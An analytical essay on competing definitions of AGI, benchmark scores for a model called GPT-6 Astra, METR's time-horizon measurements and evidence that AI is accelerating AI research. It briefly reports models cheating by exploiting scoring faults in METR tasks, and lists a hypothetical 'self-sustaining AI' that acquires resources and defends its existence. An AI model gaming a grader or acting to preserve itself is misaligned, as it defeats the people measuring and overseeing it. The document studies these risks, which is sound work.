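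OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said shortly before the launch that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and that declaring it achieved would have no significance, though he also thought it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought there was no stable definition to judge the claim against. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

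These people were all looking at the same model. Much of their disagreement is about how to define AGI, and four prominent definitions each lead to a different answer.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as doing better than people at most economically valuable work. To apply this standard, someone would have to list the kinds of paid work, weight each by its value, and compare the AI's results with those of the people who do it now. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead reports scores on tests of professional work, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on a set of internal data science tasks. Astra beat every other model listed for those two tests, but without human scores nobody can tell whether it beat people.

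Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below the model it replaced on a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis that weights tasks by their economic value, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the usual Elo formula, the older model would win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI crossed an economic threshold with Astra.

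Nobody has shown that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, thinks economic definitions give no answer without evidence that AI is replacing labour. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, argue that a definition should not require deployment, because laws or social resistance might keep a capable system out of a job. Johnson objects to the economic standard because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society rewards. Childcare, for example, appears in wage statistics when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. The Charter also leaves open whether physical work counts. If it does, robots' limited abilities are a serious obstacle to meeting the definition.

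### Generality alone

Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that language models already amount to AGI goes back to a 2023 essay he wrote with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They pointed out that the leading models of the time could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of tasks, work in several languages, and learn a new task from a few examples in the conversation. By this standard, both GPT-4 and Astra count as AGI.

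Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains much broader abilities. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world. People who lose their language through brain damage can sometimes still do mathematics or play chess, but he thinks language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

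Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential to AGI, but they also want a standard of performance. They do not consider a model general enough if it can attempt any mathematical problem but often gets the answer wrong. Their objection matters for forecasting because, if AGI arrived in 2023, it had little immediate effect on the economy. A forecaster who wants to know when large changes will come therefore has to ask about something other than when AGI arrives.

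### DeepMind's levels

The DeepMind group rates AI on two scales, breadth and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of five levels above "no AI". The group also suggests where several older definitions of AGI fit on these scales.

| Level | Required performance on most cognitive tasks | Definition of AGI that fits here |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's |
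| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Shane Legg's, and many others |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's Charter |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a model's French is compared with that of French speakers. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire people who specialise in a job rather than choosing at random.

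The September 2025 revision of the scheme placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging and no public system at Competent. Astra, which came a year later, is well past the 50th percentile in mathematics and programming. To count as Competent AGI, however, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. Astra may well be Competent, but there is no agreed set of tasks for testing this, and Morris and colleagues call their ratings approximate.

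Their scale of breadth is also crude, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A system that could do everything a software company needs but little else would be hard to classify as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

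The word "competent" also causes confusion. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses "competent AGI" for AI that is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Astra meets that definition, but a system that needs close supervision is hardly "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI.

### A score for each ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AI that scores 100 is an AGI.

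| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project's website still gave these two totals in August 2026. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, but it could not exceed 90 without some credit for storing long-term memories. The sample questions for that ability are easy for people; one requires the AI to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

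In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search the earlier parts of its work, but whether it deserves credit for this is debatable. A grader who judges only results, as DeepMind's group recommends, might give it some. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions", in which an AI uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They think the substitutes stop working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Other evaluators can reach different totals because people grade the tasks by hand.

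The equal weights are debatable too. Reacting quickly counts for as much as reasoning, and a simple sum can hide a disabling gap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reworks the score to reflect the idea that an extreme weakness in one ability impairs the whole mind. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because at least one of its scores is zero.

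AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI" by this measure. That figure doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 after about two years but made no gain on memory storage, so the remaining points may be much harder to get, or one new method might supply many of them at once.

Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, have since taken a similar approach. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose testing AI on each, which would produce a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single verdict on AGI.

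### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

OpenAI's most striking evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of François Chollet's puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small video games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no rules or stated goal, so they have to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games involve no language, numbers or cultural knowledge, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level.

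The score depends on how few actions the AI needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, then:

level score = (h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. This penalises trying everything until something works. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

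Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. In the standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra had to decide which notes to carry from one turn to the next. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, and at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the levels.

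Many news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol used the standard harness, so its 7.8% should be compared with 62.7%, as The Next Web explained when it corrected its own coverage. That is still a very large improvement in one generation.

The higher score is a legitimate measure of what people can do with Astra, because OpenAI's features are available to any developer and contain no advice about the games. The foundation had originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because researchers were writing strategies for particular games into them. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

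The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's games cover a small sample of those skills. Each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal, whereas people often have to act when the rules change and the goal is not fixed. Walsh adds that the games test only how well a system adapts to something new, which is one part of intelligence. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

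The foundation had set out this limit in advance, even if its position can now look like moving the goalposts. It admits that it wrongly expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Astra also invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game. Sceptics can no longer use ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task efficiently, but they can still point out that playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights.

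### Superhuman and poor at the same time

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. These scores alone don't show that Astra's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as people often call such a profile. Test designers choose how hard to make their questions, and a person might do worse than Astra on both tests.

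Tasks that almost anyone can do are better evidence. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus but none for remembering what someone had told it the day before. Another such task is recognizing when you don't know something. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Astra's rate of made-up answers was 51%, a big improvement on the previous model's 92% but still a strange weakness in a system that can improve a long-standing result about prime numbers.

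The ARC Prize Foundation argued in its March paper that models reason well where they already know a great deal about the subject and a computer can check their answers exactly. Companies pay to create those conditions in some fields before others. The foundation dislikes the phrase "jagged intelligence" because it thinks the models are still tied to the tasks they trained on. It says human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject in this way.

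That exaggerates the contrast, since people also reason much better in fields they know. Astra's success a few months later at games designed to be unfamiliar also counts against the strictest version of the argument. But those games have a definite way to win, so the result fits the point about exact feedback.

How uneven an AGI's abilities can be is partly a matter of choice. DeepMind's levels require a system to meet a standard on most tasks, so one that is superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at a few could still qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues require competence in every ability. Walsh's comparison with an eight-year-old is stricter still, because a critic who looks long enough will probably always find some trivial thing that a machine gets wrong. For a company deciding whether to hand a job over to an AI, the more practical question is whether the job requires anything the AI does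 badly.

### One threshold or several

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that rate performance on tasks. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, and one person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts shouldn't carry much weight. The broader and stronger argument is that better AI can't settle the dispute, because the definitions measure different things. Someone who defines AGI by labour replaced and someone who defines it by learning efficiency could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

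Disagreement over what counts as AGI is a serious problem for forecasting. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that put an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers at 2047, but of full automation of labour at 2116, though the two descriptions sound like nearly the same event. A forecast of "AGI by 2028" without a definition is even harder to use, because its author could claim that Astra, or even GPT-4, had already fulfilled it, while a critic could deny that for decades.

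A single threshold also suggests that one date matters most. Uneven systems reach different dangerous or useful abilities at different times, so Hendrycks and colleagues list several milestones that could come before or after AGI:

- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Pandemic AI* can design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
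- *Self-sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- *Recursive AI* can do all of AI research and development without people, and produce markedly better AI.
- *Replacement AI* does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

Astra shows why milestones like these are more useful. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remark about AGI led to no comparable decision. It might have had legal consequences under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, but the companies had removed that possibility in April.

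Narrower milestones still need judgement, and people will argue about what "almost every task" means, just as they argue about what AGI means. But evaluators can at least look for evidence, such as break-ins on a test network or research an AI has done alone. The bullish forecasts depend mainly on recursive AI, which a system could achieve while still failing at things an eight-year-old finds easy.

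## Whether measured progress extends to open-ended work and AI research

The best-known evidence that AI could soon do research by itself is a chart from METR. It shows that the length of the tasks leading models can complete, measured in hours of human work, has grown exponentially since 2019. But nearly all the tasks tested are programming, machine learning or cybersecurity work that a computer can score. AI researchers also have to choose which experiments to run on scarce chips and decide whether a surprising result is real, and it can take months to find out whether they chose well.

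### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to finish each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

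Next, METR runs the model six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. In a simple form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1. In that case, a model with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task.

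A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the AI can do, and the AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project. An employee who already knew the code would be faster, so a task that METR counts as two hours may take that employee much less time.

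The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts, so ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and the data to check this are not public.

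The choice of tasks has a larger effect. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer, while two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. By May, models were so capable that METR warned against relying on any measurement above 16 hours.

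### Longer tasks and judgement

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, used a set of much longer tasks and found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months. The acceleration may not be new, because the January set had already given a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase it so quickly. The two sets of tasks differ too much to show whether that slowdown has begun.

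The update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

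Two tasks are a small sample, and many people would fail at the first attempt to produce a design that METR's experts would find useful. But designing an evaluation is close to what an automated researcher would have to do, since it requires working out what would count as evidence, anticipating how the measurement might mislead, and coming up with something nobody has already tried. The result also agrees with METR's earlier work. Code can pass every automatic test and still need a lot of work before a colleague could use it, and agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole than when it relied on such tests.

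### From a week of work to a year

The 3.6-month figure makes it tempting to extend the line. In a year there are 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which together multiply the horizon by ten. Suppose that a model can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, and it takes 5.6 doublings to grow fiftyfold:

5.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 20 months

5.6 × 7 months ≈ 40 months

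An AI that can do a year's work would arrive in the second half of 2028 at the current rate, or in 2030 at the older rate.

Mistakes about the starting point have little effect on the forecast date. If the true horizon today were shorter by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date would come about four months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add two doublings, or about seven months, if k is 1.

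The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant and, less plausibly, that a year's work is a longer version of the same kind of task. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Few people do a 2,000-hour task in that sense. Year-long projects usually involve colleagues, changing goals and unwritten knowledge, all of which METR's tasks leave out. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The result is therefore best taken as a forecast for self-contained technical work with a clear measure of success.

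### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up AI research, a leading company's models should be improving faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

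The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

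The figure depends a good deal on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Including newer, unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend.

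METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, since METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The public evidence for faster improvement is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused it depends largely on trusting METR's reading of data that few others have seen. Lifland and colleagues relied on both kinds of evidence when they moved their forecasts to 2027.

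Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR applied its estimate only to well-specified tasks. A model could improve at these tasks twice as fast as before without improving any faster at deciding what to research.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

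A sequel in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

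These figures come from work that researchers wanted done, so they are a better guide than a benchmark to how much help OpenAI actually gets. They also complicate the division between verifiable tasks and those that need judgement. Inference code is fairly easy to test, since it either produces the right output quickly or doesn't, yet the agents did badly at it. Knowing a large and unusual codebase may matter as much for this work as having a clear measure of success.

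METR's curve can convert the rise from 23% to 46% into a rough growth rate. The odds of success rose from 23:77 to 46:54, a factor of 2.9. If k is 1, the time horizon grew by the same factor in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. That is slightly slower than METR's 3.6 months. The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks stayed the same, which it probably didn't. OpenAI says its agents are handling increasingly complex work, so the true growth may have been faster. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to avoid giving them, in which case it may have been slower.

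### Measuring the speed-up directly

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saves experienced programmers time by randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use it on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be wary of self-reported productivity.

The tools have improved greatly since then, but METR had trouble repeating the experiment. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably made the measured speed-up too small, since the programmers who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have attracted different people. And some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR thought that programmers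 were probably faster than a year earlier but called its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

Other methods avoid the refusals but have their own weaknesses. Surveys are cheap, but METR (2026) warned in May that people have difficulty answering complicated questions about quantities accurately. In July, METR (2026) tried working backwards from the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce, which had grown eightfold. One standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, treats research as a product of coding and everything else. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then:

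uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Every version METR tried gave an uplift above 2x, even if AI helped only with code. But these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and the formula would give an uplift of only 2x.

Each of these methods has a bias that someone could cite to dismiss its result. The 2025 experiment was the cleanest but is now out of date. Later evidence favours a real and growing speed-up, though its size is unknown.

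### When a speed-up sustains itself

Even a large speed-up in AI research would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips.

Suppose that a company's software becomes 1% more efficient. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, the company now has to add 1% more efficiency each month than it did before, because the same percentage of a larger number is a larger amount. Its existing know-how raises the amount it adds by a%. The better software also makes its AI b% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises the amount by a further c%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

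a + b × c > 1

If a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, then a + b × c is 0.9, and growth slows a little with every improvement until it dies out. If b × c rises to 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The AI Futures Model has the same structure, with a equal to 1 − β. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a has been well below 1, so companies have needed more and more research to sustain steady growth. AI has to make up the difference between a and 1 through b × c.

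In a rough estimate for AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each one-point rise in the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From the uplift that engineers reported, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to make research 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% make it four times as productive. By this estimate, the feedback from better AI to more productive research was not yet strong enough, though it had recently been getting stronger.

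The estimate dates from September, before METR published its assessment, and it relies on the same kind of self-reports that proved misleading in 2025. It is also compatible with METR's findings. Anthropic could improve its models twice as fast as before while the loop was too weak to sustain itself, because the company keeps adding staff and chips and even a weak loop speeds up the work somewhat.

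An acceleration that passes the threshold could still fade. AI may help with only part of the work, in which case Amdahl's law limits the gain. If two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model and AI improves only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Some improvements also have physical limits. If the low-level code that runs on chips already achieves half the performance the hardware allows, that performance can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as faster inference, and less with new model designs. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy improvements run out. Chips for experiments, good data or human judgement could also run short.

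Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, useful in the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only narrow abilities, so it could speed up without broad abilities improving any faster. They consider a partial overlap more realistic, with rapid progress in AI research, mathematics and programming that might later spread to other work.

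Revenue could strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data, the channel Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise. This works more slowly than software improvements, but it can relieve some of the shortages. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, two of the paper's authors, say in a short note on it that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

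### Two readings of the same evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, gives one of the most bullish readings. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubled rate of progress and works out how much faster researchers must have become. Progress comes from more chips and better methods. If each contributes half and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn need both labour and chips for experiments. If these are equally important, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for a speed-up in methods of two to three times, which implies a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. She raises her estimate to about 10x today because researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the 12x that some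 Anthropic staff report. If the effect compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Squaring makes this conclusion very sensitive to METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, the same steps give methods that improve 1.6 times as fast and an uplift of about 2.6x, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. At the top of the range, the uplift is 25x. An uplift of 2.6x would make AI a valuable tool for researchers, but at 25x people would already be doing only a small part of the work.

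In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose model the AI Futures Project used for one of its November forecasts, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without a shortage of chips rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks he has heard from economists. He thinks it was always more plausible that chips would become a limit later, which is still possible. Some improvements may also work only on larger models, so better AI could not find them without more computing power for training.

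The sceptical reading starts from the difference between benchmarks and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons on the two at an 80% success rate. He estimated from ECI scores that METR's method would give the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

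A constant gap would only delay the progress that the bullish forecasts predict. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would make up a factor of 33 in about 18 months and a factor of 133 in about 25. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore much more damaging to those forecasts than the gap's current size. His evidence covers four months at one company, and the trend looks different at lower success rates, where OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October.

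Naam discusses the objection that impossible tasks could explain part of the conflict. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe tasks too badly for anyone to do them. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon could then stay at a few minutes while the agent got much better at every feasible task. But part of a researcher's job is to notice that a request makes no sense and propose a better one, so an agent that simply fails at such tasks can't yet replace a researcher. Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and he criticises it for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

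Repeated tests on open-ended research would distinguish between the two readings. Evaluators could assemble a fixed set of real assignments, such as designing an experiment or an evaluation, and remove any that skilled people can't complete. Researchers would grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. If the 80% horizon on this set doubled every four months or so over several generations of models, judgement would be improving along with programming, and the bullish dates would be wrong by a couple of years at most. If that horizon hardly grew while the horizon on checkable tasks kept doubling, the loop would be confined to narrow abilities and people would still have to choose the direction of research. METR's November tasks are a start, but establishing a trend requires testing later models on the same tasks.

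## How quickly new abilities change the economy and science

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because they think a new ability changes little until organisations reorganise around it. Bullish forecasters can instead argue that most AI of those three years could not do a whole job, and that AI that could might spread much faster. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most people's working lives could still look familiar in 2035 even if a company automates its research staff in 2027.

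### The arithmetic behind small forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known case for a small effect in 2024. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his calculation with two others that use much the same formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × saving on each × labour's share of costs

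Acemoglu estimated that AI could do tasks worth 20% of GDP and that 23% of these would be profitable to automate within ten years. AI would therefore affect 4.6% of the economy. He expected it to save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.7%

That gain is for the whole decade and works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. It is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

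Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula that year and got a result ten times as big. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets out three possible paths to 2030.

| | Tasks AI can do | Share worth automating | Saving per task | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
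| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.7% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

The savings in the last three rows are logarithms, so 0.80 means a task's cost falls by about 55%. GDP rises by more than productivity in these scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts the GDP increases by 2030 at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%, with unemployment of nearly 12% in the extreme case.

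Acemoglu's inputs suited the chatbots of 2023, which needed a person to guide them through each short task. Agents can now finish some software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose that AI can do half of all tasks by value and halves the labour cost of each. Both numbers are guesses, but they lie within the range in the table. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the gain is:

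50% × 23% × 50% × 53.5% ≈ 3.1%

Better AI alone makes the estimated gain nearly five times as large. If half of those tasks were worth automating, the gain would be 6.7%, and if four fifths were, it would be 10.7%, or about one percentage point a year. With the AI abilities of 2024, the gain would be only 2.9% even if companies automated every task they could.

This formula multiplies diffusion by ability, so the pace depends on both. The two are also hard to separate, because a task becomes worth automating when the AI gets cheaper or more reliable, as well as when a firm reorganises.

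Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no gain so far. Their forecast is twice Acemoglu's figure, over less than a third of the time. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a careful account of what the AI of 2023 could do.

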